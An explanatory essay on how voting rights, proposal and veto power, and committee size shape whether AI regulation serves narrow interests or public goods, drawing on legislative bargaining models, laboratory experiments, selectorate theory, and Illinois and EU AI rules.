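# How the composition of decision-making bodies shapes whether AI regulation serves particular interests or public goods

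## Who votes on AI rules, and what it means for a rule to serve everyone

Many kinds of body make rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Legislatures pass statutes, and regulators fill in the detail. Standards committees write the technical specifications that firms follow to show that they comply, and the boards of AI companies decide when a model is safe enough to release. Political scientists and economists have long studied how the membership of such bodies affects their decisions, mostly in parliaments and in the regulation of older industries. Much of that work contrasts the effort a body spends on favours for identified parties with the effort it spends on programmes that benefit everybody. In AI, the favours include exemptions and delayed duties, and the programmes include a common system for reporting accidents.

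Widening a body's membership may, in some settings, lead it to make rules that serve everyone. Reformers often assume that this holds generally, but their assumption conflates several questions, the first of which is what it means to have a say.

### Five kinds of power

Suppose a country sets up a Model Safety Commission with seven members: a chair from the civil service, two people from AI developers, one from the businesses that buy AI systems, one from a consumer group, one from a trade union, and a university scientist. Power over this commission takes five forms.

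- A formal vote is a right, set down in a law, charter or rulebook, to be counted when the body decides. Each of the seven has one, and any four of them make a winning coalition, meaning enough support to carry a decision.
- Voice is a right to be heard without being counted. A hospital association sends in comments and speaks at hearings, and the commission has to listen. Then it counts seven votes, none of which belongs to the hospitals.
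- An appointment right is the power to choose or remove the people who vote. A minister names five of the members and can dismiss them; the developers' trade association picks the other two.
- Proposal power is the power to write the text that the others can only accept or reject. Here the chair alone has it.
- A veto is the power of one member or group to stop a decision. The charter lets the two developer members, acting together, block any rule on testing or reporting.

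The chair drafts a rule requiring every developer to report serious accidents within three days. The consumer, union and university members support it, giving it four votes with the chair's, but the developers threaten to use their veto. So the chair amends the draft to give systems already on sale two years to comply, and the rule passes six to one, with the consumer member against.

Developers held only two of the seven seats, but the industry got its grace period through the veto, so the seat count alone understates its influence. The minister may also have influenced the outcome without entering the room. If the scientist's term ends in the spring and the minister dislikes reporting duties, the scientist has a reason to be careful. Even the hospitals may have had some effect, if their testimony gave the chair the idea for the rule. When voice works, it does so by changing the mind of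 someone who votes or drafts.

### Public goods and particularistic goods

The grace period and the reporting duty are different kinds of benefit. *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (Volden and Wiseman, 2007) defines a particularistic good as one that benefits only the legislators who receive it, such as a project in one member's district, and a collective good as one that the entire legislature enjoys. The Mershon Center at Ohio State University, in describing the economist John Kagel's experiments to test the model, defines collective goods more broadly as those that benefit society as a whole.

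If every member of a committee works for an AI company, a rule that lowers costs for AI companies is a collective good by the narrower wording, because every member benefits, even though people outside the committee may be worse off. The wider wording is more useful for AI rules, so here a public good means something that benefits everyone affected, whether or not they paid or voted for it.

Economists use a stricter test, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. A good is public if one person's use leaves no less for others (non-rivalrous) and nobody can keep others from using it (non-excludable). National defence meets both conditions, while a bag of rice meets neither. Club goods and common-pool resources each meet one. Many people can share a club good such as a cinema showing, but the cinema can turn people away. Common-pool resources such as fish stocks are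 open to all but can run out. Whether the state or a private firm provides a good has little bearing on whether it is public.

People who act separately supply too few public goods. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to set up. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If one pays alone, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Whatever the other does, each does better by not paying, so the station never opens. The same arithmetic applies to two AI developers deciding whether to pay for a shared set of safety tests. This is the usual argument for having a body with binding powers.

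*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations) distinguishes the safe outcome from the things people need to produce it. Preventing a catastrophic accident comes closest to a pure public good, because nobody can limit the benefit to those who paid for it. Testing frameworks, safety protocols and incident response protocols (the agreed steps for handling an accident) also fit the description well, because a second regulator can adopt them without taking them away from the first.

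Incident reporting belongs with these, because one developer's report of a failure can warn every other developer and the public authorities. The findings in a bill before the Illinois General Assembly justify mandatory reporting on this ground, and also state that voluntary disclosure had been too uneven to protect the public.

Blomquist and colleagues class computing power, research money and specialised staff as rivalrous and excludable. An engineer who works for one laboratory, for example, is not working for another. A rule that gives public computing time to a named laboratory "for safety" therefore provides a private good, even if the resulting research helps everyone.

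Much safety work falls between the two. Research on how to make models do what people intend, or on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, may also make the models more capable, which gives a government or company a reason to keep the results to itself. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox" and contrast this research with measures that avoid it, such as shutdown mechanisms, access controls and documentation standards.

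A good can also move from one category to another because, according to the encyclopedia, whether anyone can be excluded from it depends partly on law and technology. A reporting scheme supplies a public good if it publishes its findings and a club good if only member companies can read them. Whoever drafts the rule chooses between the two by specifying who may read the reports.

Nobody can opt out of a public good, so everyone lives with the same amount of it. People who agree that large accidents are worth preventing can still sincerely disagree about how much delay or expense to accept in order to prevent them, so a vote against a stricter rule is weak evidence of a private motive.

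### What a narrow bargain looks like

AI rules usually favour particular interests by relieving them of a duty that others bear, and seldom by giving them money. A few forms of relief recur.

- An exemption takes an activity or a product outside the rule. The European Union's AI Act, in the amended text that appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market.
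- A delay moves the date on which a duty begins. The 2026 amendments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems and simplified the paperwork for smaller firms.
- Grandfathering spares whatever is already in use. Under the amended Act, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, a system that was on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly.
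- A liability shield protects a company from having to pay for harm that its product causes.
- A threshold decides who counts as regulated. One Illinois bill, in the text on the Illinois General Assembly website, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

None of these devices is necessarily a favour. The European research exemption covers every university and start-up as well as the large companies, and one can defend it as good for science in general. A threshold of 10^26 operations may mark where the danger begins. It would become a favour if the drafters knew that one company's model stood at 0.9 × 10^26 and raised the threshold to exempt it. Whether a rule is a favour depends on how many parties gain, whether the drafters could have named them beforehand, and whether the stated public reason would have led to the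 same wording.

In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing, for example, an Illinois bill called SB 3444. The bill would exempt developers of the most advanced models from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The exemption would cover harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that AI had helped someone make.

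In return, according to the synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, the developer had to either publish a safety protocol and a transparency report or agree to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements.

OpenAI defended the approach as good for the public, saying it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Two law professors who spoke to Munis were unpersuaded. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically depend on the state of mind behind the harm, so a test of intent or recklessness sets a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University described the exchange as near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Their reading seems better, because Munis found no measure in the bill to enforce the safety plan, so the bill offered the public little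 and developers a great deal.

### More stakeholders and the public interest

Anthropic, a rival developer, opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261. SB 3261 would have required public safety and child protection plans and created a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Two companies with similar products therefore asked the same legislature for opposite things.

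If both had held votes, they might have cancelled each other out. They might equally have struck a deal in which one got its shield and the other got reporting duties that it already met but its smaller competitors did not. We can't tell which would have happened by counting them as two stakeholders.

A decision-making body can include more stakeholders and still write rules that don't serve the public interest. A new member brings knowledge, but often also a new claim. If the invented commission adds an eighth seat for hospitals, it will learn things about medical AI that no other member knew, and it will probably also hear a request for lighter rules on medical AI. That request may be entirely fair. Blomquist and colleagues want developing countries included in the governing structures, while noting that these countries could reasonably fear that safety requirements will slow their access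 to the technology. But a body that grants an exemption for each fair claim can end up with a rule that covers very little.

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, makes the fullest case for giving seats to everyone affected. It argues that AI will affect everybody, so everybody should have a part in governing it. It defines co-governance as giving ordinary people a share of the decision-making authority, some power over the agenda, and regular meetings over months or years. The expected benefits are better decisions, because citizens know things that outsiders would struggle to learn, and less capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. The main example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where more than 14,000 of 1.3 million residents took part each year in deciding over 10 per cent of the city's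 budget, and where research that the chapter cites found less corruption and less capture. The example is encouraging, but a city budget for infrastructure and basic services is very different from a rule on testing AI models. Some of the mechanisms that the chapter suggests for AI also fall short of its own definition, because liaison officers and a process like notice-and-comment (in which an agency publishes a draft and invites written responses) let people give their views but not vote.

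One argument for a small expert body is that the subject is difficult. Blomquist and colleagues observe that the expertise needed to develop and apply safety knowledge is concentrated in a few institutions and regions, so many members of a large representative council would have to take the technical questions on trust. A small body can also act quickly, and it has fewer members who each want something for their vote. Volden and Wiseman's model gives this limited support. When members value favours and common programmes moderately, a smaller committee puts a larger share of its budget into the common programme, because each member has a better chance of making the next proposal and so holds out for more. However, the members in the model have no expertise, and a larger body provides at least some of the collective good over a wider range of preferences. A harder problem is finding disinterested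 experts. If most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, or hope to, every member of a five-expert panel may have a financial stake in the outcome.

### Questions to ask of any rule-making body

Arguments on this level of generality will not settle much, and the evidence has to come from bodies that have actually decided something. To compare a company board with a standards committee or a government task force, one needs to ask the same things of each:

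- Who holds a formal vote, and who chose them?
- What do the voters stand to gain or lose?
- Who writes the text?
- Who can block it?
- What did the body decide, and who benefits?
- What else could explain the decision?

The Illinois bill shows why the last question belongs on the list. Only legislators could vote on it, while the two companies could express their views. According to the legislature's record, on 22 May 2026 the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee, which controls whether a bill moves forward. Lawmakers passed a different bill, SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028 and lets only the attorney general enforce it, so people who suffer harm cannot sue under the act.

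It is unclear whether the shield failed because the company that wanted it had no vote. Anthropic, which also had no vote, was lobbying against it, and experts had told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass because its approach to liability was so weak and Illinois had been a leader in regulating AI. Any of these factors could have been enough to stop it.

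## A committee that divides one budget between favours and a common programme

Unlike the Illinois bill, a mathematical model can show what votes do by themselves, because it includes only the committee's rules and its members' wishes. In Volden and Wiseman's model, a committee has one budget, and each dollar spent on a favour for one member is a dollar less for a programme that benefits them all. Four numbers, including the number of members, determine the result.

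The budget can be staff time instead of money. A body that regulates AI has limited staff hours, and its members may want the staff to spend them writing exemptions for the members' own companies or running a testing programme that makes everybody's models safer.

### Dividing a dollar of favours

Volden and Wiseman started from a 1989 model by David Baron and John Ferejohn, in which a committee can spend its budget only on favours. The committee has n members, where n is odd, and a dollar to divide. One member, chosen at random with equal probability, proposes a division. Under what is known as a closed rule, the committee then votes yes or no and cannot amend the proposal. If a majority accepts, the game ends. If not, the dollar shrinks to a fraction δ of its value and a proposer is again chosen at random. A low δ can represent impatient members or a high risk that the committee will run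 out of time.

Whether a proposal passes depends on what members expect to get if they vote it down. The standard solution assumes that any later proposer in the same situation would make the same kind of offer (a stationary equilibrium). Before the next proposer is randomly chosen, each member then expects 1/n of the dollar on average, which is worth δ/n after discounting for the delay. The proposer therefore offers δ/n to just enough colleagues for a majority, gives the others nothing and keeps the rest.

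With five members and δ = 0.8, the proposer keeps 68 cents, two colleagues get 16 cents each and the other two get nothing. She takes over four times as much as each colleague whose vote she needs. Her vote counts for no more than anyone else's, so the difference comes entirely from her power to propose.

### Adding a public good

Volden and Wiseman let the proposer put part of the dollar, y, into a public good. A member who also receives a favour of size x then has a payoff of

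αx + qy

where α is the value of a dollar of favours to the member who gets it, and q is the value of a dollar of the public good to each member. If α = 4 and q = 1, a member would rather have one staff hour on its own exemption than three on the testing programme. But everyone benefits from the hour of testing, so it is worth n to the committee as a whole, against 4 for the hour on the exemption. Whenever α is below qn, the members would do best in total by spending the whole budget on testing.

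A self-interested proposer does one of three things, depending on α:

- If α is below q, she prefers the public good even to a favour for herself, and puts the whole budget into it.
- If α is above q but below an upper cutoff, she keeps part of the budget as a favour and puts the rest into the public good. Her colleagues get no favours.
- If α is above the cutoff, she spends nothing on the public good and buys a bare majority with favours, as in the 1989 model.

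How much she can keep in the mixed case again depends on what her colleagues expect from voting no. A colleague who votes yes gets qy. A colleague who votes no can expect the same public good from the next proposer, plus a 1/n chance of being that proposer and taking the favour x, all reduced by the delay. So the colleague accepts if

qy ≥ δ(qy + αx/n)

The proposer keeps as much as this allows, which makes the two sides equal. Since x = 1 − y, the public good's share is

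y = δα / (qn(1 − δ) + δα)

Oddly, the formula implies that the committee spends more on testing as its members care more about exemptions. In a committee of 25 with q = 1 and δ = 0.8, the testing programme gets 24 per cent of the budget if α = 2, 39 per cent if α = 4 and 56 per cent if α = 8. A colleague who badly wants an exemption has more to gain from voting the proposal down and hoping to write the next one, so the proposer has to offer a better programme to win that colleague's vote. Above the upper cutoff, which is α = 13 for 25 members, the programme gets nothing.

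Volden and Wiseman use this result to explain why reforms against special-interest spending often disappoint. Suppose a conflict-of-interest rule makes exemptions less valuable to the 25 members, which lowers α. Lowering α from 14 to 8 raises testing from nothing to 56 per cent of the budget, but lowering it further to 4 cuts testing to 39 per cent, because the members have less reason to reject a greedy proposal.

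Researchers disagree about how far this result depends on the simple payoff formula. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of the laboratory evidence, attributes it to linear preferences, in which each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, and states that it does not hold for more general preferences. That seems too strong, because *On the optimality of bargaining outcomes in the Collective-Particularistic multilateral bargaining game* (Cardona and Rubí-Barceló, 2012) gives the public good diminishing returns and still finds a middle range in which spending on it rises as members value it less relative to favours.

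The model is also a reason to interpret unanimous votes with care. Mixed proposals pass unanimously because every colleague gets the same public good and the same chance of proposing next. At α = 2, the proposer in the committee of 25 keeps 76 per cent of the budget and still wins every member's vote.

### What a larger committee does

The upper cutoff is q(n + 1)/2. The proposer needs (n + 1)/2 votes, including her own. A dollar of the public good is worth q to each of those voters, so it is worth q(n + 1)/2 to the whole winning coalition, while a dollar of favours is worth α to the coalition however she divides it. She pays her supporters in whichever form they value more. As the committee grows, she needs more of them, and a public good that reaches all of them at once becomes the cheaper way to pay. (Selectorate theory, which concerns the supporters that a political leader needs to stay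 in power, relies on a similar comparison of costs.)

A larger committee is therefore more likely to fund the public good at all. But it also gives the public good a smaller share, because each member has less chance of writing the next proposal.

With q = 1, δ = 0.8 and α = 4, the two effects combine as follows.

| Members | Upper cutoff for α | Share for the public good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0% |
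| 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 25 | 13 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 14% |

In all four committees, the members' total gain would be highest if the whole budget went to testing. The committee of five spends nothing on it, because α is above the cutoff and the proposer can buy two votes with exemptions. With nine members, buying enough votes becomes too expensive, so the committee funds testing. Each seat beyond nine reduces testing's share of the budget, so whether enlarging such a body would help depends on how large it already is.

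The cutoffs in the table differ from those in the 2007 article, which gave a formula that depended on δ. Volden and Wiseman corrected the formula after Ken Shotts pointed out the mistake. They had compared a proposer's payoff when everybody makes mixed proposals with her payoff when everybody hands out favours. A proposer controls only her own proposal, so the right test is whether she would gain by departing from the usual proposal once while everyone else carries on as before.

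The corrected formula passes that test. Suppose everyone expects mixed proposals, and one proposer considers winning a majority with favours alone. Each of the (n − 1)/2 colleagues she needs will want a payoff of at least qy, so she must give each of them qy/α in favours, which leaves her with a payoff of α − qy(n − 1)/2. The usual mixed proposal gives her α(1 − y) + qy, which is larger exactly when α is below q(n + 1)/2. This cutoff does not depend on the discount factor, and it is the same if we start from a committee that only hands out favours.

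The correction removes the article's claim that impatient committees are more likely to fund public goods, but not its claim about large committees. In the example, both formulas give the same shares for committees of 5, 25 and 99 members, but the committee of nine would have spent nothing on testing under the old formula.

Two of the assumptions matter a good deal for the results on size. One is that the budget stays the same as the committee grows, while every new member adds to the total benefit of the public good. Volden and Wiseman call this "admittedly problematic" and note that the results on size would change if the budget grew with the membership. Because payoffs are linear, a budget of n dollars would leave the percentages as they are, so the committee of 99 would still spend only 14 per cent on testing. In dollars, though, it would spend about 13.8, against 9.8 for the committee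 of 25. (A fixed budget also excludes the "law of 1/n", the idea that total spending rises with the number of districts because each pays only a fraction of the cost of its own projects.)

The other assumption is that members lose a lot from delay. When δ is 0.95 instead of 0.8, the committee of 99 spends 43 per cent on testing. Size should therefore do less harm in a body that can reject a draft and have another in a week than in one that meets twice a year.

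Voters in the model also have power over the proposer only because one of them may be the next proposer. In section 1's invented Model Safety Commission, the chair alone could write the text. If such a chair wanted favours, a colleague who voted no could expect only another offer from the same chair, who could make each offer slightly worse than the last and still win the vote. Under the model's assumptions, the public good's share then falls to zero, whatever the size of the committee. A chair who preferred the public good would put the whole budget into it, so when one person always drafts, the choice of that person matters far more than the number of votes.

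### Amendments

Volden and Wiseman also worked out what happens when members can amend. After a proposal, chance picks another member, who either calls a vote on it or offers an alternative. The proposer now has to satisfy someone who can write a new text immediately, and who no longer faces a 1/n chance of doing so. The public good's share in the mixed case becomes

y = δα / (q(1 − δ) + δα)

The formula no longer includes the number of members. In the running example, the public good gets 94 per cent of the budget whether the committee has 25 members or 99. The committee of five still spends nothing on it, because favours remain the cheaper way to win even when amendments are allowed. In committees like this, amendments mainly cause delay, as members left out of one coalition try to replace it with another, and Volden and Wiseman find that such a committee would prefer not to allow them.

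### Members who want different things

So far every member has had the same preferences. Volden and Wiseman's last extension adds members who value the public good more than a favour for themselves. On an AI body, these might be voting members with no financial stake in the outcome.

If three members of the committee of five are of this kind, each of them puts the whole budget into testing when chance picks them. The two who want exemptions also have to be generous. They need a vote from one of the three, and those three know that a rejection will probably lead to a better proposal. The public good's share in this case is

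y = δm / (n − δn + δm)

where m is the number of public-minded members. With m = 3 the formula gives 71 per cent. Averaged over who gets to propose, the committee spends about 88 per cent of its budget on testing, having spent nothing when all five members wanted exemptions. Enlarging that original committee to 25 members of the same kind raised the share only to 39 per cent. In the model, then, changing three of the members does much more for the programme than adding twenty.

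Even one public-minded member out of five can make a difference. When that member is randomly chosen to propose, the whole budget goes to testing, and everyone votes for it because the others value it more than what they could expect after a rejection. The other members would have voted for the programme all along, but none of them wanted to propose it.

If the other four valued exemptions even more (above α = 5.25 in this example), the public-minded proposer would have to add some exemptions to win a majority. Volden and Wiseman cite President Clinton, who promised benefits to members of Congress whose votes he needed to pass the North American Free Trade Agreement. A proposer who mainly wants favours may produce a very similar package for the opposite reason. She funds enough of the public good to win over the public-minded members, uses favours to win the remaining votes and keeps a large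 share for herself. A rule that combines a testing duty with a few exemptions could have come from either kind of proposer.

### Requiring more votes

A committee can also raise the number of votes that a proposal needs. If a proposal needs k votes, the cutoff becomes kq, by the same reasoning as before. The committee of five that spends nothing on testing under majority rule has a cutoff of 3. Unanimity raises the cutoff to 5, so α = 4 falls into the mixed range and testing gets 76 per cent of the budget. Requiring more votes has this effect because it makes favours too expensive. Once a committee is in the mixed range, a stricter rule changes nothing, since those proposals already pass unanimously.

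Cardona and Rubí-Barceló studied this more generally, with diminishing returns to the public good. When members value favours highly, the committee funds the amount that would be best for a society of k people, where k is the number of votes needed to pass a proposal. Under majority rule, the committee therefore ignores the benefits to the minority, and it counts the benefits to every member only under unanimity. Even then, it ignores people outside the committee, who may be most of those affected by an AI rule.

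They also found that a committee can reach the efficient amount without requiring more votes if it first decides how much to spend on the public good and only then bargains over the favours. During the first vote, nobody knows who will propose the favours later, so each member expects an equal share of what remains and wants the amount that is best for the group. In the committee of five, testing would get the whole budget. But this result depends on the members being alike. A company that expected to write the second proposal would have a reason to keep spending on the public good low.

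Laboratory evidence supports the prediction about stricter rules. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes an experiment by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey in which committees of five repeatedly divided a budget between private payments and a lasting public good. Depending on the rule, a proposal needed one, three or five votes to pass, and participants invested more in the public good when more votes were needed. Under all three rules, they also invested more in the early rounds than the theory predicted.

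### Testing the model with students

Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2011), in *Pork Versus Public Goods*, tested the model in 15 sessions with 250 students at Ohio State University, who bargained in groups of five over 50 "francs". Every student wrote a proposal, and the computer picked one from each group for a vote. If the proposal failed, the budget shrank by a fifth and the group tried again. Most sessions had 12 rounds, and the computer formed new groups after each round.

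The students' real earnings depended on a payoff formula like Volden and Wiseman's. Fréchette and colleagues varied the weight on private francs from 0.3 to 0.75, with the remaining weight on the public good. The corrected model predicts mixed proposals when the weight on private francs is between 0.412 and 0.677. The table gives the average share of the budget that students proposed to spend on the public good.

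| Weight on private francs | Predicted share | Proposed, all rounds | Proposed, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 92.9% | 96.1% |
| 0.45 | 48.3% | 90.5% | 93.4% |
| 0.55 | 58.3% | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 0.65 | 68.0% | 45.0% | 56.9% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 14.8% | 11.4% |

The model predicted the students' choices well at both extremes of the public good's value. When the public good was very valuable, the students spent almost everything on it. When it was worth little, most proposals divided the money among three people and left two out. Only 6 per cent of proposals in that case spent the whole budget on the public good, although doing so would still have produced the highest total earnings and would almost certainly have passed.

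In the middle range, the model predicts that the public good's share will rise from 48 to 68 per cent as private francs become more valuable, but among the students it fell throughout. Fréchette and colleagues suspected that differences between groups of students might be hiding the effect, so in two sessions they changed the weight partway through, from 0.45 to 0.55 or the reverse. The same students still proposed less for the public good at 0.55.

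At a weight of 0.45, the model predicts that the proposer will earn $20.93 and everyone else $9.30. When students kept some money for themselves, put the rest into the public good and won the vote, they earned an average of $19.51, against $17.04 for the others. The voters seem to have been responsible for this smaller gap. Students in the middle range were less likely to accept a proposal the more its author stood to earn, even when their own payoff was the same. They rejected 14 per cent of these mixed proposals at 0.45 and never rejected one that spent everything on the public good. A successful mixed proposal earned its author only 26 cents more than one that spent everything on the public good, which hardly justified the risk of rejection.

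Proposers also kept less of the budget than predicted when private payments dominated. At a weight of 0.75, proposers who offered shares to no more than a bare majority kept about 40 per cent of the budget, compared with the 68 per cent the model predicts.

Every group in the experiment had five members, but the findings still bear on the two predicted effects of committee size. The prediction that a large committee will fund the public good at all depends on the proposer choosing the cheaper way to win votes, and the students' proposals did change from public spending to private payments roughly where the model predicted. The prediction that a very large committee will fund less of it depends on members accepting a very unequal deal whenever rejecting it would pay them less, but the students often refused such deals. If members of a committee of 99 behaved like the students, a proposer who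 tried to keep 86 per cent of the budget would probably lose.

A second experiment gave the theory slightly more support. Christiansen (2015) found in *Greasing the Wheels* that making private benefits more attractive left average spending on the public good unchanged, but some individuals did hold out for more public spending, as the model predicts.

The students in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment could bargain only through proposals and votes, and communication can change the result a lot. In an experiment by Agranov and Tergiman, which *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* also covers, members of five-person committees could send each other messages before the proposal. Under majority rule, members competed for a place in the coalition by privately telling the proposer how little they would accept, and proposers kept much more than they did without messages. When a proposal needed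 every vote, members talked mostly in public and mostly about fairness, and the outcomes were more equal. Members of real committees talk to each other before they vote, so proposers on an AI body that decides by majority may be stronger than Fréchette and colleagues' experiment suggests.

In another experiment in the survey, Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman let proposers keep their position from one round to the next as long as a majority supported them. Many stayed for a long time and earned more than their colleagues. When a new proposer was picked at random each round, most groups divided the money equally among all members.

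### Experiments that changed the size of the group

Miller and Vanberg (2014) compared groups of three and seven in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*. Their 101 participants at the University of Oxford divided money under either majority rule or unanimity. The experiment shows what happens to proposers as a group grows, but not whether larger groups fund common programmes, because participants had no public good to fund.

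Under majority rule, proposers asked on average for 1.21 times an equal share in groups of three and 1.75 times in groups of seven. Under unanimity, the increase was smaller, from 1.07 to 1.28. This fits the idea that a larger group gives its proposer a relative advantage, although proposers again asked for far less than theory predicted. Under majority rule, the theory predicted that they would keep 83 per cent of the money in a group of three and 76 per cent in a group of seven, or about 2.5 and 5.3 equal shares.

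Proposals were also more likely to fail in larger groups. The closed-rule model leaves this out because its first proposal always passes. Under majority rule, 88 per cent of first-round proposals would have passed in groups of three, compared with 75 per cent in groups of seven. Under unanimity, the figures were 74 and 67 per cent. Each failure halved the remaining money, so a larger group or a stricter rule could waste part of the budget before anyone spent it.

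## Wider electorates and larger councils

The students in those experiments only had to divide their money, but a politician who divides a budget also needs enough support to stay in office afterwards. Researchers have studied what happens when the number of supporters needed grows, either because more people get the vote or because a council adds seats. Wider voting has often brought more spending on common programmes, although in some British towns it brought less. The studies of council size contradict one another.

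### Buying support with favours or programmes

Selectorate theory uses two numbers to describe a political system. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate (S) as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) as the smallest number of those people whose support keeps the leader in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine W. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members and the winning coalition a few dozen generals and officials.

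The leader can spend her budget on public goods or on private rewards that go only to members of her coalition, such as monopolies and tolerated bribes. She keeps whatever she doesn't spend.

Suppose a leader has 100 units to spend, and spending them all on a public programme would be worth 4 units to each person in the country. With ten supporters, she can give each of them 10 units, so they prefer the handouts. With 25 supporters, each would get 4 units, so they are indifferent. With 50, each would get only 2, so the programme is the better way to keep their support.

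In a country of 1,000 people, the programme produces 4,000 units of benefit and the handouts produce 100. A leader with ten supporters chooses the handouts anyway, because the other 990 people don't help keep her in office.

This leader makes a similar comparison to the proposer in Volden and Wiseman's committee, but she keeps the power to propose until a rival replaces her. In the full model, supporters get diminishing returns from both kinds of good, so the leader provides a mixture that shifts gradually towards public goods as W grows. She also has to spend more of the budget, which leaves less for herself.

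### Why a larger selectorate can make supporters cheaper

Enlarging S, by contrast, makes defecting riskier for the leader's supporters. In each round of the model, a rival tries to win some of them over by offering to spend the entire budget on his own coalition. He can't credibly promise to keep them afterwards, because once in office he will rebuild his coalition from the people he likes best, and nobody knows yet who they are. A supporter who defects therefore gives up a lasting place in the current leader's coalition for a W/S chance of one in the rival's, and that chance falls as S grows.

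If we simplify the model so that all rewards are private and each unit is worth as much as the last, the leader has to spend

m = R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

in each round to keep her coalition, where R is the budget and δ is how much supporters value the next round's rewards relative to this round's. With a budget of 100, ten supporters and δ = 0.8, the results are as follows.

| Selectorate | Chance of a lasting place under the rival | Reward per supporter | Leader keeps |
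|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3.3 | 67 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.2 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.0 | 80 |

In the first row, a defector would get 10 units at once and then an even chance of 3.3 units in every later round. That is worth as much as a certain 3.3 units in every round, so the leader doesn't need to pay a supporter more than that. She needs ten votes in every row, but a larger pool makes each of the ten supporters easier to replace. Supporters also receive less when they are more patient. With a selectorate of 100 and δ = 0.5, she would have to pay each of them 5.3 units instead of 2.2.

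Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders most prefer a large selectorate and a small coalition, the combination an autocrat gets from universal suffrage and rigged elections. A milder version could occur in an AI standards institute whose director needs the backing of ten member organisations. If the institute expands from 20 members to 1,000 but the director still needs only ten, many more organisations have a formal part in choosing the director, and the ten backing the director have less bargaining power.

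This loyalty effect depends on how much a supporter loses if excluded. A general who backs the wrong side may lose his income or his life. A large AI company dropped from a director's coalition still has its products, staff and lobbyists, so the effect should be weaker for the company. It should be stronger for a small charity whose funding depends on the institute.

The theory also implies that requiring a supermajority to remove a leader can favour handouts over public goods. Suppose the selectorate has 100 members and a rival needs 51 votes to take over. The leader can stop him with 50 supporters, and in the earlier example she would keep their support with the programme, since handouts would be worth only 2 units each. If the rival needs 80 votes, she can stop him with 21 supporters and give each of them nearly 4.8 units, so she goes back to handouts. Requiring more votes helped the public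 good in section 2 because the proposer had to win them, but here the challenger has to win them. If an AI body required two-thirds of its members to adopt a rule and two-thirds to dismiss its chair, the first requirement might therefore favour public goods while the second favoured handouts.

### Testing the theory across countries

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues scored coalition size on a five-point scale built from existing data on political regimes. They reported that larger coalitions were associated with higher incomes, more civil liberties, better public health and less corruption. But countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, which also have independent courts, newspapers and opposition parties, so the researchers had to control for democracy to show that coalition size mattered by itself.

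Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the main tests hadn't controlled for democracy. In the regressions for *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors had replaced the democracy score with the part of it that the sizes of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) could not predict. Any variation that coalition size and democracy shared then counted as an effect of coalition size, and the estimated effect was the same as if they had left democracy out.

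When Clarke and Stone put the actual scores for democracy and national income back into the regression on government spending, the coefficient on coalition size went from 2.32 to −4.47, so larger coalitions were associated with lower spending, the opposite of the prediction. Of the 70 coefficients they re-estimated, 28 lost statistical significance and five became significant with the opposite sign. The book's estimate that life expectancy was nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest was more than four times too high.

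Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, where they accepted the criticism of the method and ran new tests without that method. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it also explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

The reply preserves much of the theory, but it requires separating the effect of coalition size from that of the rest of democracy, which is difficult when the data for both come from similar sources. The distinction matters for bodies that regulate AI because, if much of the benefit comes from a free press and independent courts, a committee won't gain it by adding voting members.

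The loyalty effect has been tested less well than the main claim. W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99 in the original data, so regressions could hardly separate their effects. A larger selectorate was also associated with higher government spending, both before and after Clarke and Stone's correction, whereas the theory predicts that it lets leaders spend less.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a better measure of coalition size using data from V-Dem, a project that collects detailed data on political institutions. They compared it with eight common indicators of regime type across 30 measures of government policy. The new measure generally did better, even when they looked only at democracies or only at non-democracies. The result among democracies is the most useful here, because a simple contrast between free countries and dictatorships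 can't explain it.

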